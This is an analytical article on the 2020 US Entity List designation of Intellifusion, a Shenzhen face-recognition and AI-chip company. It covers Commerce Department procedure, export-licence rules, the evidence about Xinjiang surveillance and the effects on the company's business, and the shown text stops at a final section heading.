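# Intellifusion and the US Entity List: the 2020 designation over surveillance in Xinjiang

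## What the Commerce Department did, and what the listing requires

Intellifusion, an artificial-intelligence company in Shenzhen, southern China, designs AI chips and makes computer-vision systems that pick out faces and objects in camera images. In May 2020 the US Department of Commerce announced that it would put the company on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that may not receive items covered by US export rules without a licence. It did so on human-rights grounds. US officials held that Intellifusion was enabling the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in north-west China.

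Intellifusion was founded on 27 August 2014. Its chief executive, Ning Chen, initially held 70 per cent of the shares and Tian Dihong held the other 30, according to Intellifusion's *History, Development and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of the application proof (a draft prospectus) that the company filed in Hong Kong in April 2026. The company launched its first neural processing unit, a processor for machine-learning work, in 2015 and began mass-producing the DeepEye 1000 chip in 2018. It also used the DeepEye name for a face-recognition product. According to Stock Analysis' *Shenzhen Intellifusion Technologies Co., Ltd*, a profile on a market-data site, Chinese public security systems adopted that product to identify criminals, and the company also worked on "safe city" projects, the industry's term for city-wide camera networks.

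That profile fits Intellifusion around 2020 better than it fits the company today. Its shares have traded in Shanghai since 4 April 2023 under the code 688343. *Intellifusion Bets Big on Inference AI Chips as Demand Surges* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that by mid-2025 the company was turning towards inference chips, which run trained AI models. In the summary of its Hong Kong application, Intellifusion puts these chips first, though it still sells "smart urban management" systems and still has city departments as customers.

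### The announcement and the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, made the listing through a rule titled *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020). Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, signed the rule on 15 May 2020, and the department announced the decision on 22 May. BIS wrote only of an "impending addition" in the press release, which is reproduced in the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Commerce Department to Add Nine Chinese Entities Related to Human Rights Abuses*. The rule took effect on 5 June, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, at 85 FR 34503.

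So suppliers had two weeks' warning and could still ship as before during that time. BIS also exempted cargo already on its way to a port of export on 5 June to fill an actual order, if the old rules allowed it to ship without a licence.

BIS added nine parties under this rule and sorted them by role. It found that two of them were themselves "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests: the Institute of Forensic Science of China's Ministry of Public Security, and a yarn maker, Aksu Huafu Textiles. It placed the other seven, all technology companies, in a second group that was "enabling" such activities:

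- CloudWalk Technology
- FiberHome Technologies Group
- Nanjing FiberHome Starrysky Communication Development, a FiberHome subsidiary
- NetPosa
- SenseNets, a NetPosa subsidiary
- Intellifusion
- IS'Vision

BIS's allegation against Intellifusion therefore concerns its role as a supplier. BIS made the same one-paragraph allegation against all nine parties and published no facts specific to any of them. The law firm Baker McKenzie read the rule as an extension of the October 2019 action, in which BIS listed 28 parties over Xinjiang, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition company SenseTime. A separate rule, issued the same day as Intellifusion's listing, added 24 more parties on military grounds.

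BIS listed the company as "Intellifusion", with two aliases, Shenzhen Yuntian Lifei Technology Co., Ltd. and Yuntian Lifei, which are romanised forms of its Chinese name. Exporters screen their customers against these names. The only address in the entry is an office in a software park in Shenzhen's Longgang district, while NetPosa's entry includes an office in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang.

Some press reports wrongly called Intellifusion a subsidiary of NetPosa, probably because of the punctuation in the rule. BIS wrote "NetPosa and its subsidiary SenseNets; Intellifusion; and IS'Vision", which names only SenseNets as a subsidiary, but a reader who misses the first semicolon will take Intellifusion for a second. Intellifusion's own ownership record also rules out a corporate parent. Two individuals owned the whole company in 2014, and straight after the Shanghai flotation the largest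 shareholder it named was Chen, who personally held 23.56 per cent.

### How a party gets onto the list, and off it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in February 1997, according to FreightWaves' *BIS adds 12 to Entity List*, and the list can include any foreign person, business, research institute or government body. In an August 2008 rule, BIS widened the grounds for listing and wrote a listed party's right to ask for removal into the regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008).

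The End-User Review Committee decides whether to add a party to the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Any member department may propose an addition, and the committee votes within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. Adding a party requires a simple majority, which is three votes whether four or five departments take part.

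Removal takes a unanimous vote, so one department's objection can keep a company on the list at this level. A department that loses the vote may appeal to a higher interagency committee, then to a review board and finally to the President. The higher committee and the board can decide without unanimity. A single objection can therefore be overturned, but only if a department that favors removal is willing to appeal.

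The legal test is whether there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that a party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is well below proof. The committee needs facts that it could state, but no rule requires it to make them public, and a significant risk of future involvement can be enough on its own.

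The regulation also gives five examples of such activities, ranging from support for terrorism and certain arms transfers to obstruction of US checks on where exported goods ended up. None mentions surveillance or repression, but the list is only illustrative, so the committee could base its 2020 decision on the general wording about foreign policy interests. In March 2023, almost three years after listing Intellifusion, BIS amended the regulation to state that those interests include "the protection of human rights throughout the world". The phrase was still in the eCFR's *Part 744* as of July 2026.

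Intellifusion had no chance to answer the allegation before the restriction began. US agencies must normally publish a draft rule, invite comments and leave some time before the final version takes effect, but Congress exempted export-control rules from all three duties in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS invoked that exemption here. The argument for secrecy is that a company with months of warning could stockpile the goods that the rule is meant to deny it.

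A listed company has the right to write to the committee's chair afterwards, with supporting evidence, to request removal. BIS may remove a party that no longer engages in the conduct behind its listing and is unlikely to resume it. The members vote on the request under the same timetable and unanimity rule, and their decision cannot be appealed within the agency. BIS says the committee also reviews the whole list every year, so a listing can change without a request.

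### What the entry demands

Under the 2020 rule, anyone needs a licence from BIS before exporting, re-exporting or transferring within China any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if Intellifusion is a party to the transaction. The EAR are the US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. Intellifusion counts as a party if it is the purchaser, the intermediate consignee (who receives the goods on their way to someone else), the ultimate consignee or the end user.

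Suppose a distributor in Singapore stocks American-made network switches and Intellifusion orders ten. Sending them to Shenzhen is a re-export and needs a licence, even though the distributor is not American and the goods left the United States long ago. A licence is also needed if a Chinese trading company places the order on Intellifusion's behalf, because Intellifusion is still the end user, or if Intellifusion pays for the switches and has them delivered to an unlisted customer, because it is the purchaser. A supplier who ships without a licence risks criminal and administrative penalties.

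BIS allowed no licence exceptions for Intellifusion, so every shipment to the company needs its own authorisation. Licence exceptions are standing permissions in the EAR that let exporters ship many controlled goods, such as low-value consignments or replacement parts, without applying for a licence.

How BIS treats an application depends on the item. It promised case-by-case review, with no lean either way, for eight control numbers from its classification system and for one group of unclassified goods. In plain words:

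| Control numbers | What they cover |
|---|---|
| 1A004.c, 1A004.d, 1D003 | Detectors for chemical, biological and radioactive agents, detectors for traces of explosives, and the related software |
| 1A995, and the unclassified goods in the note to it | Protective and detection equipment of lower sensitivity, including consumer and medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents |
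| 1A999.a | Other radiation detectors and monitors |
| 2A983, 2D983, 2E983 | Equipment for finding explosives and detonators, with its software and technology |

These are safety goods, which a maker of vision software and chips hardly needs for its business. For at least one of the nine, Nanjing FiberHome Starrysky, BIS later added items "necessary to detect, identify and treat infectious disease" to those it reviews case by case, according to the current eCFR text.

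For everything else, the policy is a presumption of denial, which means BIS will refuse the application unless the supplier shows good reason to grant it. This is milder than the flat "policy of denial" that BIS applies to some parties on the list. Still, many suppliers would rather drop the customer than spend time and legal fees on an application that will probably fail.

### Which items are subject to the EAR

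Everything above turns on the phrase "item subject to the EAR". The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, and exporters have to start there, because someone whose item and activity both fall outside the EAR owes nothing under them. An item can be a physical good, a piece of software or technology in the sense of know-how, such as a design file that an engineer sends by email. There are four main ways for an item to come within the rules:

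1. It is in the United States, wherever it was made.
2. It is of US origin, wherever in the world it now is.
3. It is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of controlled US content.
4. It is foreign-made and falls under a foreign direct product rule, which reaches certain items because US technology, software or equipment went into making them.

The first two are very broad. Most everyday goods appear on no control list but are still subject to the EAR, under the label EAR99, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) already used. An American exporter can normally send an EAR99 item such as an office chair to a Chinese customer without a licence, but needs one to send it to Intellifusion.

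For foreign-made goods going to China, the threshold is 25 per cent controlled US content. *Subject to the EAR*, a guide from the training firm Learn Export Compliance, defines this as US content that would itself need a licence for export to the country where the finished product will be used. A Korean factory selling a $1,000 camera to Intellifusion would therefore need a licence if the camera contained $300 of controlled US chips (30 per cent), but not, on this test, if it contained $200 (20 per cent).

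The test is based on the destination country, so American parts that can go to China without a licence count as zero, even though shipping the same parts loose to Intellifusion would require one. The Korean camera could therefore contain $600 of ordinary American components and still stay below the threshold. BIS allows no threshold for some sensitive goods and attaches extra conditions where the US content includes encryption, but foreign manufacturers of ordinary electronics still have considerable room to use American parts.

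The fourth route was narrow for Intellifusion in 2020. BIS had just widened a foreign direct product rule to stop chipmakers abroad from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, but Baker McKenzie noted that the wider rule did not cover the newly listed parties. BIS introduced the Footnote 4 designation, which brings a listed party under a broader rule of this kind, only in October 2022.

### What the listing does not do

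The Entity List restricts what can be supplied to Intellifusion. Newspapers often call an entry a sanction or a blacklisting, but both words suggest broader restrictions than the law imposes. Unlike the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, the Entity List does not block a party's property under US jurisdiction or bar Americans from dealing with that party. The entry does not stop an American from buying Intellifusion's products or shares, or a bank from lending to it, although other US laws may.

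The listing also does not ban all sales. A supplier may still sell Intellifusion anything that is not subject to the EAR, such as a Chinese server with too little controlled US content to be covered. Published software, including most open-source code, is also outside the EAR, which matters to Intellifusion because its business is machine learning. The company could keep the American equipment it already owned in June 2020, but a later proprietary software update from the US maker would be a new export and need its own licence.

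## The Xinjiang allegation, and how Intellifusion and Beijing answered it

### The charge

The Bureau of Industry and Security made its published case against Intellifusion in one sentence. It wrote that all nine listed parties "have been implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, forced labour and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Wilbur Ross had announced the listings in similar terms, citing the nine for complicity, according to *BIS Adds 33 Chinese Companies to the Entity List* (2020), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

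Some parts of that sentence can apply only to some of the parties. Forced labour is a more obvious charge against Aksu Huafu, the yarn maker, than against a company that makes face-recognition systems, so the part relevant to Intellifusion is presumably surveillance. But BIS did not match charges to parties or cite any contract, product or date. It also did not define "enabling", which could mean anything from fitting cameras inside a detention camp to selling software to the ministry that oversees police forces across China.

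BIS also said it wanted to review shipments to the nine in advance, to keep American goods and software from being used in the same activities. This reason could hold even if Intellifusion had done nothing in Xinjiang by 2020, as long as there was a real risk that it would. The general worry was well founded. An Associated Press investigation, carried by Fortune (2025), found that US companies had sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies. It also reported that American technology helped the authorities track and grade nearly the whole Uyghur population of Xinjiang.

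### Face recognition in the Xinjiang campaign

The evidence for the campaign itself is strong. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that Xinjiang police used for mass surveillance. Its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, said that since late 2016 the government had subjected 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to mass arbitrary detention, forced indoctrination and limits on movement, and cited credible estimates that up to one million people were in detention. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that China had committed serious human rights violations in the region and that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

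The police app belonged to a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Healy's *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (2021) explained that cameras use face recognition to identify people as they pass, while nearby devices called wifi sniffers record the unique identifiers of their phones. The platform links the two, adds data from other sources and flags people it rates as possible threats. Leaked documents from 2019 showed that many of the people it flagged then went into detention camps, according to The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang*.

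A supplier of face recognition could therefore have enabled the campaign quite directly. But that doesn't explain why the committee picked Intellifusion from so many suppliers. Millward and Peterson (2020) counted more than 1,400 Chinese companies providing face, voice and gait recognition and other tracking tools to Xinjiang's security industry, of which the US had listed only a handful. The committee may have had unpublished information about Intellifusion's work in Xinjiang, or it may have chosen prominent companies. Intellifusion was prominent, having raised 1 billion yuan (about $141 million) weeks before the announcement (EqualOcean, April 2020).

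### The public evidence on Intellifusion

The most specific public evidence is a patent Intellifusion filed in 2018 for an image retrieval method and device. In it the company described Uyghur face detection, according to Healy, who works for IPVM, a US research outlet that covers the surveillance industry. Uyghur face detection is software that judges from someone's features whether the person is Uyghur. In a 2019 filing, SenseTime gave the example that police might use such a function to search for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard".

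IPVM's findings on the patents became news in January 2021, about eight months after the Commerce Department's announcement. US officials may have known of the filing earlier, but BIS did not cite it.

Healy pointed out that developers have to train ethnicity detection separately from face recognition, using thousands of Uyghur faces labelled by hand, which probably takes thousands of hours. If Intellifusion built the feature described in its patent, it did so on purpose. But companies often describe features in patents that they never build, and no public document shows this one in an Intellifusion product.

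Much of the demand for Uyghur detection came from outside Xinjiang. A 2017 police standard recommended that face-recognition systems detect ethnicity, and a supplier of the standards told IPVM that vendors should treat "recommended" as mandatory. Authorities in Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu asked for Uyghur detection in their tenders, and IPVM listed 12 such government projects across China over two years. IPVM researcher Charles Rollet told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that any Chinese face-recognition company with police customers is "going to have this kind of Uighur-detecting analytics", in a story BreakingNews.ie published as *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs*. If Rollet is right, Intellifusion probably did build the feature. That would be serious, but it would not show that the company operated in Xinjiang, because it could have sold the feature to police almost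 anywhere in China.

Intellifusion had police customers. In a company profile from about 2018, it wrote that its DeepEye system had helped police solve more than 5,000 cases since going live in Shenzhen's Longgang district in 2015. It claimed more than 10,000 connected devices, over 15 billion face records, and customers in more than 80 cities. It also wrote that the Ministry of Public Security had chosen it as a security technology provider for national-level conferences. The places it named include Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Qingdao and Henan province, but none in Xinjiang. Because the company named only a few of the 80 cities, this is weak evidence that it had no customers in Xinjiang.

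The company's accounts put a tighter limit on its direct sales to Xinjiang, though only for recent years. In its annual report for 2024, Intellifusion put revenue from north-west China at 114,100 yuan (about $16,000) out of 908 million yuan. The north-west normally includes Xinjiang as well as provinces such as Shaanxi and Gansu, so direct sales to Xinjiang that year were close to nothing. But revenue from the region had fallen by 99.15 per cent, so it was roughly 13.4 million yuan in 2023, or 2.7 per cent of the total. Intellifusion did not break this down by province. We can infer little from either year about the period before May 2020, and an integrator based elsewhere could have bought Intellifusion's equipment and installed it in Xinjiang without the sale appearing under the north-west.

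Healy's report also gives an idea of what stronger evidence looks like:

| Company | Business in Xinjiang | Uyghur detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | A $46 million project in Moyu county, with face-recognition cameras at 967 mosques; a $53 million project in Pishan county that covered a re-education centre | A feature in the description of a camera on its own website |
| Dahua | Nearly $1 billion in contracts, including $686 million in Yarkant county | "Real-time Uyghur warnings" in its police software |
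| Tiandy | An office in Urumqi that promoted its work for police and courts | An option in its developer software |
| Intellifusion | None given | The 2018 patent |

The New York Times named CloudWalk, another company in the May 2020 group, in its 2019 reporting on software that picked out Uyghurs. It also named SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, but not Intellifusion. No known procurement notice, local subsidiary or newspaper investigation places Intellifusion's products in Xinjiang.

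The US case is therefore stronger on risk than on past conduct. Intellifusion sold face search to police in dozens of cities and described Uyghur detection in a patent, so it could plausibly have become involved in the Xinjiang campaign, and a significant risk of that is enough under the committee's legal standard. But BIS wrote that the nine entities "have been implicated", which is a claim about past conduct, and no public evidence directly supports that claim for Intellifusion.

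### Intellifusion's answers

The company's most direct known reply came in January 2021 and concerned the patent. SenseTime, Alibaba, Baidu, Intellifusion and SensingTech each said that the references to ethnicity or Uyghurs in their filings did not reflect the system's intended use, according to Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed*. As reported, that answer could be true even if Intellifusion's engineers had built the feature, and it does not address where the company sold DeepEye.

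Denials of this kind also call for some caution. Megvii went further than Intellifusion and told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that it had not developed ethnic labelling tools. But IPVM found a confidential test report from January 2018 on Huawei's website, in which Huawei listed a "Uyghur alarm" among the basic functions of Megvii's system and recorded that it passed. No such document has surfaced about Intellifusion, so its answer remains uncontradicted, though it is also unsupported.

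Intellifusion and its advisers have presented the designation to investors as a business risk without discussing the reasons for it. In a 2023 supervision report on Intellifusion, CITIC Securities, the bank that sponsored its Shanghai flotation, gave the date of the designation and described the effects on purchasing and research. It wrote that removal was uncertain because the international situation was changing and hard to predict. The bank did not mention Xinjiang, Uyghurs or human rights in that passage. When Intellifusion described the risk in its Hong Kong application of April 2026, it neither stated nor contested the grounds for the designation.

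Other companies have been more outspoken. Within days of its own listing in December 2024, Uniview, a surveillance-camera maker in Hangzhou, said that the decision had no factual basis and that no US agency had ever investigated the company or collected evidence from it (Shi, 2024, *US Decision to Blacklist Uniview Is Groundless, Chinese Video Surveillance Firm Says*). Intellifusion could make the same procedural complaint.

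Intellifusion's reticence is still not an admission. Risk disclosures warn investors about possible losses, and companies seldom use them to argue their innocence. A Chinese company that depends on government customers also has a motive to avoid the subject, because denying any role in surveillance in Xinjiang would come close to conceding that such work is wrong, which is not Beijing's position.

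### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government has defended the campaign and said little about individual suppliers. The foreign ministry objects to Xinjiang listings as interference in China's internal affairs and an abuse of export controls. China denies any abuse and describes the camps as vocational training centres that help fight extremism, according to the version of the patent story on Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's site. The Chinese embassy told the foundation that cameras in Xinjiang do not "target any specific ethnicity".

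Chinese authorities have contradicted the embassy in their own documents. In a draft face-recognition standard that IPVM uncovered in 2017, the Ministry of Public Security listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" as the categories for recognising ethnicity. The ministry never published the draft, but the tenders in Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu specified the same distinction. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), a study of government records from Xinjiang itself by the US research group C4ADS, found that signs of ethnic identity were among the triggers for surveillance. If the embassy were right, Intellifusion would have had nothing to enable, since cameras in public places are common in many countries and selling them to police is ordinary business.

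Beijing's general denial is weak, but that does not strengthen the specific charge against Intellifusion. The existence of a campaign with more than 1,400 suppliers does not establish what Intellifusion supplied.

### Removal in practice, and what would settle the dispute

Intellifusion would have difficulty arguing for its removal from the Entity List because BIS has not published the details of its allegation. The company could argue that it never worked in Xinjiang, or that it has stopped. Either argument would probably require giving US officials records of its sales to Chinese police, which the Chinese authorities might not allow.

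There is no public sign that Intellifusion has asked to be removed from the Entity List. CITIC Securities mentioned no request in 2023 when it called removal uncertain. A company can make a request privately, so one may exist.

The US can also remove a party from the list for reasons other than evidence. In November 2023 it removed the Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science as part of a deal in which China agreed to resume cooperation against fentanyl trafficking. BIS had placed the institute in the more serious group in 2020, among those "engaging in" abuses. From the outside, Intellifusion does not appear to have comparable bargaining value.

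The US government may have good reasons for keeping its facts secret, such as protecting an informant or an intercepted message. Readers without access to those facts can neither dismiss the charge nor treat it as established. A single contract could change that. C4ADS, for instance, found a 2024 government contract for a vocational school in Xinjiang run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions. Its analysts could identify the buyer, the place and the equipment from that document alone. The equipment included US chips and face-recognition hardware for tracking students' movements, meals and curfews. An authentic contract of this kind for DeepEye, from before May 2020, would largely prove the US government's case.

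Intellifusion would find it harder to prove the opposite. Its most useful disclosure would be a record of where its systems were installed between 2017 and 2020, including systems that integrators bought, and a list of the personal attributes DeepEye could detect at the time. An independent auditor would have to check both, because Intellifusion's own word would persuade few of its critics.

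## How far the listing cut Intellifusion off from US technology

### The company's account

Intellifusion's *Application Proof*, its Hong Kong draft prospectus of 29 April 2026, contains the company's fullest public account of how the Entity List designation affected its business. The company believes the designation should have no material impact on the group, and its sanctions lawyers and the banks sponsoring the flotation reached a similar view. The company also reports that no material investor, customer or supplier has withdrawn because of the designation or given notice that it intends to.

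The legal part of this argument holds for now. BIS listed only the parent company, and under its published guidance the restrictions do not in themselves extend to legally distinct subsidiaries. A subsidiary can therefore order American goods that the parent cannot. But BIS forbids an unlisted company to buy goods on behalf of a listed one that could not buy them itself. For example, D-infuture Tech, a wearable-device company in which Intellifusion has owned 51 per cent since April 2024, may buy ordinary American microphone chips for its own earbuds. If it passes some of them on to Intellifusion, that is a transfer within China and needs a licence.

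The claim about business partners is narrower than it sounds. A foreign supplier that dropped Intellifusion in 2020 and was then replaced might not count as a material supplier in 2026, and a firm that refused to deal with the company from the start would not count at all. The lawyers and sponsors also work for the company, but a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal liability, which is some reason to take the factual claims seriously.

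Intellifusion acknowledges in its risk factors that it cannot obtain products subject to US export rules unless the supplier gets a licence, and that it may not find substitutes of the same quality at a similar cost. It says some suppliers may refuse even lawful business because they misunderstand the listing, cannot work out whether their goods are covered, or worry about their reputation. It also warns that its results could suffer if it stays on the list for a long time.

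Two of the other risks Intellifusion describes concern its chips, and the first is its reliance on licensed technology. It developed its inference chips using outside designs for processor cores, high-speed communication and storage interfaces, and video and image processing. Chip designers commonly license such designs, and Intellifusion plans to license more. In its risk factors, it lists the types of technology but not the licensors, so outsiders cannot tell from that list how much of the technology is American.

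The second is manufacturing. Intellifusion is "fabless": it designs chips and pays others to make them. It depends on a few suppliers for wafers, packaging and testing, and warns that it might not be able to replace them quickly on comparable terms. Its overall purchasing looks less concentrated, with the five largest suppliers receiving 35.8 per cent of its spending in 2025, but that figure combines chip production with server hosting, cloud computing and software services. A company can also spend modestly on a foundry and still be unable to do without it.

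### The Footnote 4 designation

On 7 October 2022 BIS tightened the restrictions considerably by giving Intellifusion a Footnote 4 designation, which brought it under a broader foreign direct product rule. Until then, a supplier outside the United States mainly had to check whether its goods came from the United States or contained too much controlled American content. Since the designation, it has also had to check how the goods were made.

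BIS introduced the designation as part of a wider package of chip controls. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) describes the package's aim as restricting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance.

The rule works in three steps:

1. **How was the item made?** An item made outside the United States meets this test if it is the direct product of certain US-controlled technology or software. It also meets the test if it comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of such American technology or software, or if a major component of the plant is. A major component can be a single machine that is essential to production.
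2. **Is a Footnote 4 company involved?** The rule applies if the supplier knows that such a company is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. It also applies if the supplier knows that the item will go into something the company makes or has ordered.
3. **What follows?** If the answer to both questions is yes, the item is subject to the EAR even if it contains no American parts. The supplier needs a licence, and BIS presumes denial for most applications.

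BIS defines "knowledge" here to include awareness that something is highly probable. It can also infer knowledge when a supplier deliberately avoids the facts, so a foundry can't protect itself by declining to ask who is behind an order.

### One chip, before and after

Suppose that in 2021 Intellifusion sent the finished design of an ordinary camera chip to a foundry in Taiwan, which made the chip there without controlled American components and shipped it to Shenzhen. The chip has never been in the United States, is not of US origin and is well below the 25 per cent threshold for American content. The foundry uses American machines, but the broad rule covering foreign products made with such machines was aimed at Huawei. Unless another product rule covered the chip, the foundry could deliver it without a licence.

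The listing could still have hindered Intellifusion while it was designing a chip. Engineers use specialised software to lay out and check modern chips. If Intellifusion's software was American, the company could not update it without a licence. It might therefore have had out-of-date design tools even if a foundry was willing to make its chips.

Now suppose that Intellifusion sends the same foundry the same design in 2023. The foundry makes the chip with, say, an American-designed etching machine that is essential to production, and it knows that Intellifusion is the buyer. The chip is now subject to the EAR, and the foundry needs a licence that it will probably not get. It would still need one if it shipped the chip directly to one of Intellifusion's customers, because Intellifusion would still be the purchaser. The same is true if an unlisted subsidiary placed the order and the foundry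 knew that the chip was going into Intellifusion's own product.

BIS has since made foundries more wary of Chinese designers in general. In January 2025 it issued a rule for chip fabricators out of concern about misrepresentation by some designers, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements For Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). The rule requires foundries to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre processors. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explained that on 19 November 2026 BIS reduced the ways to overcome this presumption for designers that are not "approved" or "authorized". The remaining options depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Even an unlisted Intellifusion subsidiary designing a chip for its own use would probably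 struggle to get an advanced foreign foundry to make it.

### Moving production to China

Intellifusion says that in 2020 it became able to produce its chips entirely in China. It works with Chinese companies for wafers, packaging, substrates (the base layer on which a chip sits in its package) and mass-production testing. It says this arrangement keeps costs predictable, lets it respond quickly to urgent orders and keeps deliveries steady when global supply chains are volatile.

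The year suggests a connection with the listing, but the company does not say whether it finished the move before or after June 2020, and it had other reasons to use local factories. In 2023 CITIC Securities, its Shanghai sponsor, still described effects of the listing on purchasing and research. This suggests that the company had been affected but had found ways to cope.

Domestic production protects Intellifusion from a foreign foundry's refusal, but it does not clearly take the chips outside US law. The Footnote 4 rule covers plants anywhere outside the United States, and transfers within China as well as exports. If a Chinese foundry makes Intellifusion's chips on a line that includes a covered American-derived machine, the foundry appears to need a BIS licence to deliver them within China. BIS has much less power to inspect or punish a Chinese foundry than a Taiwanese one with American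 customers, so domestic production may still give Intellifusion considerable protection in practice.

Intellifusion states that, to the best of its knowledge, it has not obtained or used "U.S.-origin items subject to the EAR" in a way that requires a licence. This assurance does not cover foreign-made items, which are the subject of the Footnote 4 rule, so it could be accurate even if Chinese-made chips reached the company without a licence that US law required. Elsewhere in the filing, Intellifusion warns that its suppliers might break the product rules and that it could then face an investigation or penalties itself, but this risk warning is not evidence of a violation.

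The company's chip designs may also reflect what Chinese factories can make. Its DeepEdge chips combine several small pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package. Intellifusion says this lets it increase computing power and memory bandwidth using a domestic manufacturing process, and it plans to keep adapting its designs as that process develops. Chipmakers with access to the best foundries also use chiplets, because small pieces are easier to make without defects, so using them does not by itself prove that Intellifusion is constrained. Still, unlike its foreign competitors, a designer that can use only domestic factories depends on their progress.

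Intellifusion has sold computing power as a service since April 2023, and its long-term contracts typically include capacity for both training and running AI models. Its own chips are built for running models, so the training hardware presumably comes from another maker, which the company does not name in its account of these contracts. The parent company could not buy covered American processors without a licence, but renting time on a machine that someone else owns is different from receiving the machine. Server-hosting and cloud companies are among Intellifusion's main suppliers.

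BIS has now moved to restrict large-scale renting of computing power. Morrison Foerster reported that a November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide companies headquartered in China with computing power above a set threshold. The rule applies whether or not BIS has listed those companies.

### Why ownership matters

Intellifusion's case rests on the distinction between parent and subsidiary, which nearly disappeared in 2025. At the end of September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own 50 per cent or more, alone or together. D-infuture, at 51 per cent, is just above that threshold, as is a joint venture in which Intellifusion holds 30 per cent and another listed company holds 25. BIS also amended the part of the regulations that contains the product rules, so subsidiaries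 would probably face the Footnote 4 restrictions as well.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and shortly before the suspension expired, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the listing therefore binds only the parent, as before the rule, and D-infuture can buy on its own account. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) linked the extension to the truce between the two governments. The subsidiaries' access therefore depends partly on negotiations that Intellifusion does not control.

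BIS suspended the amendments themselves, so Intellifusion understates the suspension when it calls it a moratorium on enforcement. Its claim that the rule does not apply retroactively to corporate structures that already existed is less convincing. A purchase that D-infuture made before the rule would be safe. But if structures from before September 2025 were exempt for new purchases too, the rule would not cover most existing subsidiaries of listed companies and would serve little purpose.

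If the rule returned, it would matter more to Intellifusion now than in 2020. The company entered the consumer business by acquiring D-infuture, and that business brought in 46.6 per cent of its revenue in 2025. Intellifusion would have to replace any American parts in its consumer products or persuade a supplier to apply for a licence.

### What the accounts can show

Intellifusion's revenue grew by 164.7 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while it lost money every year:

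| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| City, transport and other industry systems | 469.1 | 253.8 | 174.2 |
| Chips, computing power and chip-design licences for businesses | 31.1 | 248.6 | 536.1 |
| Consumer devices and modules | 0 | 405.7 | 623.9 |
| Other revenue | 5.8 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| **Total revenue** | **506.0** | **917.4** | **1,339.3** |
| **Net loss** | **384.1** | **572.2** | **411.8** |

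These figures show that the listing did not stop Intellifusion from functioning, but it may still have affected the company. The series starts in 2023, almost three years after the listing, so it has no earlier year for comparison. Even with earlier figures, measuring the effect would require knowing how Intellifusion would have done unlisted, which no accounts can show.

Much of the growth also came from sources that are weak evidence of access to American technology. Excluding the consumer business, revenue rose by only about 1 per cent in 2024, from 506.0 million to 511.7 million yuan. It then rose by 40 per cent in 2025, helped by computing-power contracts. One of these, with a company called Deyuan Fanghui, provides 4,000 petaflops of capacity over three years (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). zhangxinyue (2025) put the contract's expected revenue at 1.6 billion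 yuan, of which about 200 million was booked in the first half of 2025. A few such deals can greatly change the revenue of a company this size, and the largest customer's share rose from 17.4 per cent in 2023 to 37.0 per cent in 2025.

China's market for inference chips and related products and services grew by an average of 99.4 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, according to a market study that Intellifusion cites. Intellifusion's revenue grew by about 63 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, and its share of that market was still below 1 per cent. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but Intellifusion may have grown more slowly than its market. Restrictions on American chips may also have brought it customers. It wants to be an alternative supplier for large companies that are diversifying their sources of computing power, and it reports rising demand for local hardware. Any such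 benefit would come from the wider controls on chips, and it could hide harm that the listing did to Intellifusion in particular.

The losses are also weak evidence of harm. Intellifusion spent 445.5 million yuan on research and development in 2025, more than its net loss, and young chip companies often lose money while they develop products. It attributed the larger loss in 2024 partly to share awards for staff. Some of the research budget may have gone toward replacing technology that the listing made unavailable, but the company does not report such spending separately.

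Intellifusion's revenue from city, transport and other industry systems fell by 63 per cent in two years. This was the only one of its three main business lines to shrink, and the one closest to the reason for the listing. The Entity List is not a good explanation for the fall, because Chinese city governments can still buy from the company.

### American capital

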